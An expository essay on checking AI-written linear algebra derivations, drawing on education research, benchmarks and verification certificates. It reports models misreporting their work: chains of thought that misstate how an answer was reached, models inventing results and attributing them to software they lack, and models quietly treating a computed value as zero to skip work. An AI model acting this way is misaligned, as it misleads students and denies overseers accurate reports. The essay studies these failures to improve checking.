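# What research on worked examples predicts about checking AI-written derivations in linear algebra

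## What does it mean to check a derivation?

A derivation is a written sequence of steps from a problem to an answer, and checking one means deciding whether to believe it. Many linear algebra students now get derivations from AI tutors that write them on request. Researchers in mathematics education have studied for decades how students read written solutions and how often they notice the mistakes. Companies that build AI systems now need people to do something similar with their models' output, and it is an open question how far the findings about students apply to these checkers.

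A student reads a tutor's solution in order to learn. It serves as a worked example, a problem with its full solution laid out for study, and novices often learn more from studying such examples than from solving the same problems unaided. Because the student is learning the method, a correct final answer is of little use if an earlier step relies on a false rule. An overseer is a person who judges a model's outputs in order to train, approve or correct the model. The overseer has to decide whether to accept or reward the output, and may not learn any linear algebra in the process.

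A student who believes a bad step repeats it in the exam, whereas an overseer who rewards one makes the model more likely to write it again for every later user. The overseer also has far more to read. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that human judging becomes more expensive as models' reasoning grows longer, and that judges may themselves need a model's help to find errors on tasks near the limit of expert ability. However, an overseer often has the answer key, which a student with a homework sheet usually lacks.

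### One system, solved by row reduction

Take three equations in three unknowns:

x + 2y + z = 4
2x + 5y + 4z = 8
3x + 7y + 6z = 11

A solution is a triple of numbers that satisfies all three at once. The letters only mark positions, so one can drop them and keep the coefficients and right-hand sides in an augmented matrix, with a bar in place of the equals signs:

```
1  2  1 |  4
2  5  4 |  8
3  7  6 | 11
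```

Row reduction, also known as Gaussian elimination, solves the system with three operations. One can make two rows trade places, scale a row by any number except zero, or change a row by adding some multiple of a different row to it. Each operation has an inverse of the same kind, so the set of solutions stays the same. The aim is to produce zeros in the lower left corner until the last row contains a single unknown.

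1. Subtract twice row 1 from row 2. The new row 2 is (0 1 2 | 0).
2. Subtract three times row 1 from row 3. The new row 3 is (0 1 3 | -1).
3. Subtract the new row 2 from the new row 3. Row 3 becomes (0 0 1 | -1).

The last row is now z = -1. Row 2 is y + 2z = 0, so y = 2, and row 1 then becomes x + 4 - 1 = 4, so x = 1. The solution (1, 2, -1) is unique because each row left exactly one possible value for one unknown. A step in such a derivation is valid if it applies one of the three operations and computes the new row correctly, which is a more precise standard than checkers have in most other fields.

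### Chains of thought and rewards

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text one small piece at a time. Each piece it writes becomes part of the input for the next. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer. For the system above, it would look much like the numbered list. Writing out the steps helps with the calculation, because once the model has written (0 1 2 | 0), it can use that row in the next subtraction instead of doing everything at once. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include among the other benefits that the steps give an expert something to verify.

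Developers improve these models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt gets a score (the reward), and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. With an answer-based reward, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. This takes little effort and needs no human reader, but it has small flaws. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model may solve the problem but write the answer in a format that the program does not recognise.

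The larger weakness shows in the arithmetic of a widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization. In the form that Yang and colleagues give, the model writes a group of attempts at one problem, and attempt *i* with reward *r<sub>i</sub>* receives the weight

(*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the system above and four of them reach (1, 2, -1). With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1 and each wrong attempt gets -1. The weight applies to the whole text of the attempt, so training reinforces an incorrect row in an attempt that reaches the right answer, and discourages two correct subtractions in an attempt that goes wrong in the last line.

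A step-based reward scores the individual steps, using either human judges or a process reward model, a second model trained to score steps. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), answer-based reward gives no guidance on the reasoning and leaves room for shortcuts such as memorised patterns, while step-based reward can make training less stable and reasoning chains needlessly long.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school word problems and models much weaker than today's. A model trained on the correctness of its final answers got 23.5% of the answers wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. People then read the solutions with correct answers and marked wrong steps. They found at least one in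 19.8% of the answer-trained model's solutions, compared with 11.4% of the imitating model's. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if two raters must both see an error and rises to 31.7% if one is enough, so people disagreed considerably about the steps even in grade-school problems. Uesato and colleagues single out teaching as a place where wrong steps matter, because they are harder to filter out than wrong answers when the final answer is correct.

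Some problems have no final number to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) make this point about proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, since a proof problem asks for the derivation itself. They instead trained their model on scores for rigour, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

### Three questions about the same page

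A checker can ask whether the answer is right, whether each step is valid, and whether the steps reflect how the model produced the answer. People often treat these three questions as one, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI-written mathematics.

The answer to the running system can be checked without looking at the elimination, by substituting (1, 2, -1) into the three equations to get the required 4, 8 and 11. Checking whether the steps are valid requires reading them. If every step is valid, from copying the problem to reading off the result, the answer must be right, but a right answer does not show that the steps are valid. For example, a derivation's second step might give (0 1 3 | 1), with the minus sign missing, and its third step might still give (0 0 1 | -1). Subtracting with the row as written should have given (0 0 1 | 1) and z = 1, so both steps are wrong even though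 the solution is correct.

Models sometimes write down a wrong value and then continue from the correct one. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, when it is 13, and then uses 13 in the next calculation without comment. Models can also follow correct steps with a wrong answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of elementary tasks, looked at 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them by small, fast models. In 42 of these failures, the model had derived the correct result step by step and then written down a different final answer.

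Whether a flawed step affects the final answer depends on how later steps use it. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), most errors in models' reasoning never reach the final answer, often because the model abandons the approach in which the error occurred. A student may still copy the abandoned steps, including the error, into their notes.

A derivation is faithful if it reports how the model produced its answer, which is separate from whether its steps are valid. A person could guess (1, 2, -1), confirm it by substitution, and then write out the elimination above. Every step would be valid, but none would show how the person found the answer. Barez and colleagues cite a similar case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced the model's internal computation found something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60, working alongside ordinary addition.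 When they asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was the textbook method of carrying digits. A derivation can also be faithful but invalid, if the model reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately.

A student mostly doesn't need a derivation to be faithful. A tutor who writes out a clean elimination from memory teaches row reduction just as well as one who works it out afresh. Whether an overseer needs faithfulness depends on the decision. To approve a single solution, an overseer needs the answer to be right and perhaps the steps to be valid. But an overseer who reads the chain of thought to predict what the model will do on the next problem, or to find out whether it took a shortcut, needs the text to report accurately how the model reached its answer, which valid algebra does not guarantee.

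### Detection, false alarms and the base rate

Checkers make two kinds of mistakes. They pass wrong derivations, and they flag correct ones. Suppose a checker reads 100 derivations, 10 of which are wrong.

| | Flagged as wrong | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong derivations | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct derivations | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong derivations that the checker flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct derivations that the checker flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. The base rate is the share of derivations that are wrong before anyone checks them, here 10%. It depends on the pile of derivations, not on the checker's skill.

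A single accuracy figure hides most of this. The checker in the table made 89 correct decisions out of 100. A checker who passed everything without reading a line would have made 90. The separate rates can also show where a checker is weak. When *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared small models with leading ones as checkers of proofs, the small ones missed flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average, while the false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. Their trouble was missed errors. (Readers of this literature should beware of the term "false positive", which in that paper means a correct proof that the checker rejects and in Shao and colleagues a wrong proof that the checker accepts.)

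The base rate also depends on what counts as wrong. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes a panel of models that looked for defects in the reasoning of another model, nemotron-3-super, on problems from AIME 2026, a school mathematics competition. That model answered 80% of the problems correctly, so the base rate of wrong answers was 20%. The panel flagged an average of 0.99 defects per derivation when the answer was right, including 0.17 fatal ones, and 4.86 when it was wrong, including 2.31 fatal ones. A checker who counts any defective step as an error therefore faces a much higher base rate on the same derivations.

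### How often models are wrong in late 2026

The leading models now seldom fail on easy problems. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, without calculators or code, on elementary tasks that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The top five still answered 96 to 98% of them correctly on a single try, and about three-quarters of all the wrong answers came from misreading images. On the mathematical and symbolic tasks, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had a 98.3% chance of getting all sixteen attempts right when given four closely related problems four times each.

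*LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J., 2026) tested ten slightly older models on linear algebra, again without tools, using 220 problems at each of three matrix sizes. At three by three, the size of the running system, 100 of the 2,200 answers were wrong, and 72 of those were on eigenvalue problems, which require finding the roots of a polynomial. The task closest to the elimination above was finding a matrix's rank, the number of nonzero rows left after row reduction, and the models got 196 of 200 right. Two of the ten models made no mistakes at this size. Wrong answers rose to 394 at four by four and to 662, or 30%, at five by five. A student using a current model on a textbook system should expect to see a wrong answer very rarely, which makes it harder to stay alert for one.

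Derivations in research mathematics can be so long that few people can check them by reading. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal frontier model. One proof is 199 pages long, and another is 62 pages long and depends on two other new results from the same release. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three withdrawals and 14 repairs within days, and they regard such repairs as normal at the frontier of mathematics. For 42% of the problems, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

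Even when a computer has checked a formal proof, a person still has to check that it proves the intended theorem, just as a flawless elimination of a miscopied system solves the wrong problem. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) is a report by the committee that reviewed an AI proof in theoretical physics. A computer could check whether the formal proof was valid, but it was harder to determine whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to establish this, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof then passed.

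## Where do linear algebra derivations go wrong?

Most errors in linear algebra derivations are either slips or conceptual errors. A slip is a wrong calculation within a correct method, such as a lost minus sign. A conceptual error is the use of a false rule or a misunderstanding of what a result means. A reader can catch a slip by redoing the arithmetic, but the arithmetic may be correct even when the rule behind it is false, so the reader has to know that the rule is false.

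### Two slips in the running system

The running example is the system with rows (1 2 1 | 4), (2 5 4 | 8) and (3 7 6 | 11), whose solution is (1, 2, -1). The first step subtracts twice row 1 from row 2. In slip A, the writer computes the third entry, 4 - 2, as 3 and does everything else correctly.

1. Row 2 becomes (0 1 3 | 0) instead of (0 1 2 | 0).
2. Row 3 becomes (0 1 3 | -1), as it should.
3. Subtracting row 2 from row 3 gives (0 0 0 | -1).

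The last row is the equation 0 = -1, so the derivation concludes that the system has no solution.

Slip B is the missing minus sign from the earlier example, where the writer works out 11 - 12 as 1 in the second step. This time the writer continues correctly from (0 1 3 | 1) and ends with (7, -2, 1).

In both derivations, every step after the slip is valid, because a row operation uses only the current rows. The later steps correctly solve a different system. Undoing the first step from (0 1 3 | 0) gives (2 5 5 | 8), so after slip A the derivation correctly shows that the system with 5z instead of 4z in the second equation has no solution. After slip B, it correctly solves the system with 13 instead of 11 in the third equation. A reader who misses the one wrong entry will find nothing else wrong. Substituting (7, -2, 1) into the original equations would expose slip B, but slip A leaves no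 solution to substitute.

Anyone who marks derivations line by line has to decide how to mark these later steps. *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (Zhang and Graf, 2025) labels a step "conditionally correct" if its only errors are inherited from earlier steps. Under that rule, slip A counts as one wrong step. A marker who compared each line with the true values would also reject the third step and the conclusion.

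### A false rule for matrix products

For ordinary numbers, (ab)² = a²b². A student or a model may carry this over to matrices and write (AB)² = A²B². The left side expands to ABAB and the right side to AABB. Turning ABAB into AABB requires replacing the BA in the middle with AB, but the order of multiplication usually matters for matrices.

The rule does hold for diagonal matrices, whose entries are zero everywhere off the main diagonal, because their diagonal entries multiply separately, like ordinary numbers. If A has 2 and 3 on its diagonal and B has 5 and 7, both sides have 100 and 441. It fails for

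```
A = 1 1      B = 1 0
    0 1          1 1
```

Here AB has rows (2 1) and (1 1), and squaring it gives the left side below. Squaring A and B before multiplying them gives the right side.

```
(AB)² = 5 3      A²B² = 5 2
        3 2             2 1
```

A writer who believes the rule can reach the matrix on the right without making an arithmetic mistake, and a second person who repeats the calculation will get the same matrix. Testing the rule on an easy example, such as a diagonal one, may even make things worse because the example appears to confirm it.

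### Misreading the last row

Some conceptual errors come at the very end, after a correct calculation. In a system of three equations, row reduction often leaves rows 1 and 2 with nonzero leading entries for x and y, and the last row then determines how many solutions there are:

- (0 0 5 | 10) means 5z = 10, so z = 2 and there is one solution.
- (0 0 0 | 0) means 0 = 0, which puts no condition on z, so there are infinitely many solutions.
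- (0 0 0 | 3) means 0 = 3, so there is no solution.

A writer who mixes these up can get every row right and still state a false conclusion. Rechecking the rows will not find the error, because it is in the sentence after them.

### What 131 students got wrong

*Undergraduate students' conceptualization of elementary row operations* (Tatira, 2023) examined how 131 trainee teachers in South Africa answered two test questions on linear systems. The trainees were in the third year of their degree and were studying linear algebra for the first time. The first question asked them to solve a system of three equations by Gauss-Jordan elimination, which continues row reduction until the entries above and below the diagonal are zero and each row gives the value of one unknown. The system in the second question had a parameter, a, among its coefficients.

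| | Gauss-Jordan question | Parameter question |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 53 | 2 |
| Partly correct | 58 | 102 |
| Wrong | 11 | 15 |
| Blank | 9 | 12 |

In the first question, most of the students with partly correct answers had trouble with the calculations. One added -14 and 5, got -11 instead of -9, and used the wrong number through to the end, much as in slips A and B. Tatira had deliberately jumbled the order of the unknowns, and six students went wrong before calculating anything because they copied the coefficients into the matrix in the order they appeared. The figure of 53 somewhat understates how many could solve the system, because some students found the unknowns early and stopped before reaching the form the question required.

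The second question gave the system

x + 2y - 3z = 4
3x - y + 5z = 2
4x + y + (a² - 14)z = a + 2

and asked which values of a give one solution, infinitely many, or none. Subtracting three times row 1 from row 2, four times row 1 from row 3, and then the new row 2 from the new row 3 leads to

```
1   2   -3       |   4
0  -7   14       | -10
0   0   a² - 16  |  a - 4
```

If a = 4, the last row is all zeros and there are infinitely many solutions. If a = -4, the last row is (0 0 0 | -8) and there is no solution. Any other value of a gives exactly one solution.

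Seventy-nine students began the row reduction but did not get the last row right. Tatira classes this as procedural error. Many of these students calculated imprecisely, but some seem not to have understood the method, such as one who left a 4 in the first column and went on to clear the next entry. Others avoided the parameter by replacing it with a number. One student set a = 1 because it made the matrix easier to reduce, and another used a = 2. Six computed the determinant of the coefficients, which is zero exactly when a square system does not have a unique solution, and then got stuck. The determinant alone does not show whether a system without a unique solution has infinitely many solutions or none.

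Another 20 students completed the row reduction correctly but had trouble interpreting it. Nine of them could not connect the last row to the number of solutions. The other eleven set up roughly the right equations but did not combine them. For infinitely many solutions, a² - 16 and a - 4 must both be zero, which rules out a = -4 even though it satisfies the first condition. Only two of the about 22 students who reached the correct last row drew the right conclusions from it. Tatira links this to teaching that starts with systems with a single solution, where a student rarely has to interpret the last row.

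These results come from one class, whose teacher also set the test, marked it and sorted the errors. The counts also miss some misreadings, because the 79 students without a correct last row could not show whether they could interpret one.

### ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024

Early versions of ChatGPT made the same kinds of errors, sometimes on easier problems. Bagno, Dana-Picard and Reches (2023), in *ChatGPT may excel in States Medical Licensing Examination but falters*, gave it this system:

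x - y + z = 0
2x + 2y - z = 0
x - y - z = 0

ChatGPT added the first and third equations to get x = y. The second equation then gave z = 4x, and substituting that into the first gave y = 5x. These steps are all correct, and since y equals both x and 5x, every unknown must be zero. But ChatGPT set aside x = y, kept the other two results, and concluded that there were infinitely many solutions.

When the researchers asked the older model to use Gaussian elimination, it got the right answer. They then asked how one system of equations could have two different solution sets, and it falsely claimed that elimination works fully only when the equations are independent. The newer GPT-4 first said that the first and third equations were identical, in effect misreading the problem. Asked again in the same session, it gave several correct solutions and then another wrong one. Because its answers varied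 this much, one correct derivation was weak evidence that the next would be correct.

The next paper by the same researchers, Bagno, Dana-Picard and Reches (2024), in *ChatGPT in Linear Algebra*, reports large improvements. ChatGPT now solved a plain three-by-three system without error. It still failed on a system with a parameter:

x - y + az = 2
x - ay + z = 1
x + ay - z = -2a

Subtracting row 1 from row 2 gives (0, 1 - a, 1 - a | -1). If a = 1, this row becomes (0, 0, 0 | -1), so the system has no solution. ChatGPT then added (-a - 1)/(1 - a) times row 2 to row 3, which divides by zero when a = 1, without treating that case separately. It concluded that the system has a solution for every value of a. It also said that every value except 1 gives a unique solution and, in the next line, that a = -1 gives infinitely many. Bagno and colleagues note that computer algebra systems, programs that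 manipulate formulas by fixed rules, can also ignore such special cases.

Some of the errors reported in the 2024 paper were purely conceptual. For example, ChatGPT said that no linear map from the plane to three-dimensional space is one-to-one, but the map that takes (x, y) to (x, y, 0) is. ChatGPT's argument shows only that such a map cannot reach every point of three-dimensional space. Both papers report individual conversations, so they show what kinds of errors occurred but not how often they occur.

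### Error counts for newer models

The best source for error rates is LinAlg-Bench, the benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues. They also used a model to classify every wrong answer by its first wrong step, and its labels matched their own on 92.6% of the 593 answers they labelled by hand. In the table, which combines their categories, slips include wrong signs, other arithmetic mistakes, and numbers that the tested model misread or miscopied.

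| First error | 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 72 (72%) | 217 (55%) | 286 (43%) |
| Wrong method from the start | 1 (1%) | 17 (4%) | 41 (6%) |
| Invented or abandoned calculation | 17 (17%) | 107 (27%) | 312 (47%) |
| Other, such as a cut-off answer | 10 (10%) | 53 (13%) | 23 (3%) |
| All wrong answers | 100 | 394 | 662 |

On small matrices, the models' errors were mostly slips in calculation. In a larger row reduction, for instance, Qwen2.5-72B added four-fifths of row 1 to row 4 instead of subtracting it, and so wrote -1/5 rather than 31/5.

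On large matrices, models most often failed by abandoning the calculation and making up a result. This happened mostly with eigenvalues, which the ten models got wrong in 296 of 300 attempts on five-by-five matrices. A typical answer set up the right equation, described the calculation as complicated, and then gave results supposedly from software the model had no access to. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, attributed an invented factorisation to a computer algebra system. Invented results can look plausible. In nine of 20 answers that were pure guesses, the eigenvalues added up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, as the true eigenvalues must.

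Smaller fabricated steps occur in otherwise ordinary derivations. While computing a determinant, DeepSeek-V3 correctly calculated an entry as -10 but then treated it as zero, which let it skip part of the calculation. A careful reader could spot this by comparing two neighbouring lines.

The averages hide large differences between models. Finding the rank of a five-by-five matrix takes up to ten elimination steps, and the ten models together got 35 of 200 such problems wrong. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 34 of those errors, and the other five, including OpenAI o1 and GPT-5.2, made one.

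Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether a better method would help the weaker models calculate determinants. These models mostly used cofactor expansion, which breaks a determinant into many smaller ones with alternating signs. Row reduction needs far fewer operations. It gives the determinant as the product of the reduced matrix's diagonal entries, with a change of sign for each row swap. The researchers took five-by-five determinants that five of the models had got wrong and told each model to use row reduction instead. Of 171 usable answers, nine were right, seven of them from Mistral Large.

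The rows were usually correct for two steps and went wrong at the third or fourth, where the first fractions that later rows depended on appeared. Cofactor expansion takes more work, but its parts are mostly separate whole-number calculations. In row reduction, each new row reuses earlier ones, so an early wrong fraction makes everything below it wrong, as the wrong entries do in slips A and B. The running system never produces a fraction, which makes it easier than many textbook systems. Some language models can still do row reduction well. OpenAI o1 mostly chose it unprompted and got all 50 determinants right.

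Zhang and Graf labelled every step of the solutions they examined, whereas LinAlg-Bench records only the first error. They tested GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on three kinds of problem, with ten problems of each kind and three attempts at each problem. The kind closest to the arithmetic in a row reduction was multiplying two five-digit numbers. OpenAI o1 got all 30 attempts right, DeepSeek-V3 got 28, DeepSeek-R1 got four and GPT-4o got two. Procedural errors, which are roughly slips, were the most common. Conceptual errors appeared mainly when the models had to find whole numbers satisfying an equation between powers, a problem with no standard routine. Some final answers were wrong even though no step contained a clear error, so labelling steps does not always locate the fault. OpenAI o1 also assigned the labels, and experts verified only some of them.

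All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the error rates above will be higher than those a student would see with a current AI tutor.

### Errors in tutoring

A tutor can make mistakes in hints and explanations as well as in the final answer. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on college algebra. The models got 85.5% of final answers right on average, from 74.5% for GPT-4 to 97.3% for GPT-4o. Evaluators then posed as students and asked the models for guidance rather than the answer. Reviewers judged the teaching to be good in 90% of these conversations but found only 56.6% entirely free of errors. A single wrong statement meant a conversation was not counted as error-free, so the 56.6% is not directly comparable with the 85.5%. Still, many of the conversations must have combined good teaching with at least one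 error.

A model can still make errors when it is given the right answers. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025), GPT-4 had the lecturers' solutions and scoring guidelines when it wrote feedback on a practice exam in introductory statistics. About 7% of the 2,389 feedback messages contained errors, ranging from small technical inaccuracies to misleading explanations of a concept. The researchers counted anything that might confuse a first-semester student as an error, which is a stricter standard than most benchmarks use and a sensible one for teaching.

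### How the models' errors compare with the students'

Both groups often made slips and had trouble with fractions. One of Tatira's students admitted to being afraid of "those nasty fractions", and others multiplied whole rows by large numbers to avoid them. Tatira found that students who tried this tended to make more mistakes. Both groups also misread their input, either copying jumbled coefficients into the wrong columns or treating two different equations as the same.

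It is harder to say whether models make fewer conceptual errors than students. In LinAlg-Bench, only one of the 100 wrong answers on three-by-three matrices began with the wrong method, but each question specifies the quantity to compute and has a standard procedure. Tatira's second question had students choose a method and interpret the result. No LinAlg-Bench question is about how many solutions a system has, so a model had little chance to misread the last row of a reduced matrix. The benchmark also records only the first error in each answer, so any misreading that follows a slip is not counted. When researchers did ask ChatGPT such questions, in the conversations of 2023 and 2024, it soon misread conclusions and missed cases.

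Students and models differ most clearly in what they do when they cannot finish. Some of Tatira's students left the page blank, and others stopped halfway, so the marker could see where they had given up. A few replaced the parameter with a convenient number and carried on. The models in LinAlg-Bench did something similar, and it was their most common failure on the largest matrices, usually with a complete, neatly formatted answer. A reader used to students' work may expect a writer in difficulty to leave a gap, but whether readers notice errors without one is a separate question.

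## Can an answer be checked without reading the steps?

Many answers in linear algebra are easier to check than to find, and a reader can often check them without looking at the derivation at all. How much such a check proves depends on whether it is complete. Every right answer passes a complete check and every wrong answer fails it. A check is merely necessary if every right answer passes but some wrong ones do too. Failing a merely necessary check proves an answer wrong, but passing it leaves the matter open. (In the theory of proof systems, "complete" has a weaker meaning, namely that true claims pass.)

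### Substitution

Slip B, the missing minus sign in the running system, led to the answer (7, -2, 1). Substituting it into the three equations gives

- 7 + 2(-2) + 1 = 4, which is right,
- 2(7) + 5(-2) + 4(1) = 8, which is right,
- 3(7) + 7(-2) + 6(1) = 13, where the equation has 11.

Checking an answer by substitution requires testing it in every equation. Here the slip changed only the third equation, so a reader who stopped after two would have accepted the wrong answer.

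In matrix notation the system is Ax = b, where A holds the coefficients, x the unknowns and b the right-hand sides. For n equations in n unknowns, computing Ax to check an answer takes n² multiplications and n(n - 1) additions. Dumas, Kaltofen and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Time Interactive Certificates for the Minimal Polynomial and the Determinant*, describe solving a linear system as the simplest problem with an optimal check, because checking takes about as much work as reading the coefficients. With three unknowns, the check takes 15 operations and row reduction about 28, so a student saves little work. With 100 unknowns, the check takes 19,900 operations and row reduction about 680,000.

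Substitution can prove that an answer is a solution, but not that it is the only one. When a = 4 in Tatira's question with the parameter a, the triple (8/7, 10/7, 0) is a solution, but so are infinitely many others. A tutor who called it "the solution" would be wrong, even though the triple passes the check. Finding two different solutions proves that there are infinitely many, because every point on the line through them is also a solution. Substitution would also have caught ChatGPT's false claim from 2023 that a system had infinitely many solutions with y = 5x and z = 4x. If x = 1, the triple is (1, 5, 4), and the second equation, 2x + 2y - z = 0, becomes 8 = 0.

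### Proving that there is no solution

Slip A led to the row 0 = -1 and the conclusion that the running system has no solution. Trying triples one by one could never prove that none works. A reader needs extra data, called a certificate, to confirm such a claim without following how the writer reached it.

For a system Ax = b with no solution, the certificate is a list of multipliers, u, one for each equation. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results must cancel every unknown on the left and leave a nonzero number on the right. In matrix notation, uA = 0 and ub ≠ 0. A solution would have to satisfy an equation like 0 = -8, so none exists. Every system without a solution has such a u, and checking it takes about 2n² operations.

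Tatira's system with a = -4 is an example:

x + 2y - 3z = 4
3x - y + 5z = 2
4x + y + 2z = -2

The multipliers u = (-1, -1, 1) subtract the first two equations from the third, which leaves 0 = -8. The first two equations add up to 4x + y + 2z = 6, but the third sets the same expression equal to -2.

Anyone who does row reduction can find u by keeping track of which rows went into the last one. In slip A, the last row was supposed to be row 3 minus row 2 minus row 1 of the original matrix, so u is again (-1, -1, 1). On the right-hand side, 11 - 8 - 4 = -1, which matches the derivation. But uA = (0, 0, 1), so the combined equation is z = -1 instead of 0 = -1, and the certificate fails. This value of z is correct. A failed certificate disproves only the argument for the claim, since some other u might have worked. Disproving the claim itself requires a solution, such as (1, 2, -1).

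Dumas and colleagues stress that the procedure includes checking the certificate, so the checker does not assume it is correct. The certificate can therefore come from the same untrusted writer as the answer. A student who doubts an AI tutor's "no solution" can ask the tutor for the multipliers and do the additions by hand.

### Inverses, eigenvectors, null spaces and determinants

B is the inverse of a square matrix A if AB is the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the running system, the inverse is

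```
 2  -5   3
 0   3  -2
-1  -1   1
```

Multiplying the inverse by A in either order gives I. The inverse also proves that the system has only one solution, because multiplying both sides of Ax = b by it forces x to be (1, 2, -1). The multiplication check is complete, but a full matrix product takes about 2n³ operations by the usual method, roughly as many as computing the inverse. Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory*, prove that checking an inverse is essentially as hard as checking any matrix product.

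An eigenvector of A is a nonzero vector v that A only scales, so that Av = λv for some number λ, the eigenvalue. Checking one takes a single multiplication. For the matrix with rows (2 1) and (1 2), the vector (1, 1) goes to (3, 3), so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. Checking that a list of eigenvalues is complete takes more work. An n × n matrix has at most n eigenvalues, so a list of n different ones is complete if each has an eigenvector that passes the multiplication check. The eigenvalues must also add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, but wrong answers can pass that test. For this matrix, 4 and 0 would pass, although the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. Some of the guessed answers in LinAlg-Bench passed the sum test.

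The null space of A is the set of all vectors v with Av = 0, and a basis for it is a set of independent vectors whose combinations give every vector in the null space. To check a proposed basis, a reader has to confirm that Av = 0 for each vector, that the vectors are independent, and that there are as many of them as the dimension of the null space, which is the number of unknowns minus the rank of A. For the single equation x + y + z = 0, the dimension is 3 - 1 = 2. The vector (1, -1, 0) satisfies the equation, but a basis needs a second vector. Adding (2, -2, 0) gives the right number, but it is a multiple of the first. Adding (0, 1, -1) instead completes the basis.

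The count often takes the most work, because finding the rank usually means doing row reduction. *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra* (Dumas and Kaltofen, 2014) gives a certificate for the rank of matrices that are mostly zeros or have a special structure. Checking the certificate takes two matrix-vector multiplications and a little extra work, with a small chance of error.

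A determinant is a single number, so there is nothing to substitute it into. If the answer is zero, a nonzero vector w with Aw = 0 proves it. For other values, row reduction can supply a certificate. For the running system, put the multipliers from the three elimination steps (2, 3 and 1) below the diagonal of a matrix L, and call the reduced matrix U:

```
L = 1 0 0      U = 1 2 1
    2 1 0          0 1 2
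    3 1 1          0 0 1
```

If LU = A, the determinant of A is the product of U's diagonal entries, which is 1 here. Slip A would have produced a U with a last row of zeros, and so a determinant of 0. Multiplying L by that U gives (2 5 5) as the second row instead of (2 5 4), so the reader can also see where the slip happened.

For very large matrices, computer scientists have designed checks in which the checker questions the party that computed the answer. In one protocol from the 2016 paper, the party that computed the determinant first commits to two polynomials derived from the matrix. The checker then picks a random number and asks for the solution of a linear system that depends on it. If either polynomial is wrong, the solution will almost certainly fail to match their values at that number. *Elimination-based certificates for triangular equivalence and rank profiles* (Dumas, Kaltofen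 and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar protocol for matrices without many zeros.

| Claim about an n × n matrix A | Check | Operations, roughly | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x solves Ax = b | Ax = b | 2n² | Yes |
| Ax = b has no solution | uA = 0 and ub ≠ 0 | 2n² | Yes, given u |
| B is the inverse of A | AB = I | 2n³ | Yes |
| v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ | Av = λv and v ≠ 0 | 2n² | Yes |
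| These are all the eigenvalues | Their sum equals the diagonal sum | 2n | No |
| These k vectors are a basis of the null space | Each gives Av = 0 | 2kn² | No |
| The same claim | Also independence and k = n - rank | Up to order n³ | Yes |
| The determinant is 0 | Aw = 0 and w ≠ 0 | 2n² | Yes, given w |
| The determinant is d | LU = A, and U's diagonal multiplies to d | ⅔n³ | Yes, given L and U (no row swaps) |

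### Freivalds' test

The slow checks in the table mostly involve verifying a matrix product. In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to do this with random numbers. To test whether AB = C, his method sets each entry of a vector r to 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. It then computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares that with Cr, so it never has to compute AB.

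Take the matrices A, with rows (1 1) and (0 1), and B, with rows (1 0) and (1 1). Their product has rows (2 1) and (1 1). Suppose a tutor gives C with rows (2 1) and (1 2), so the last entry is wrong. There are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | Error exposed |
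| (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (3, 3) | Error exposed |

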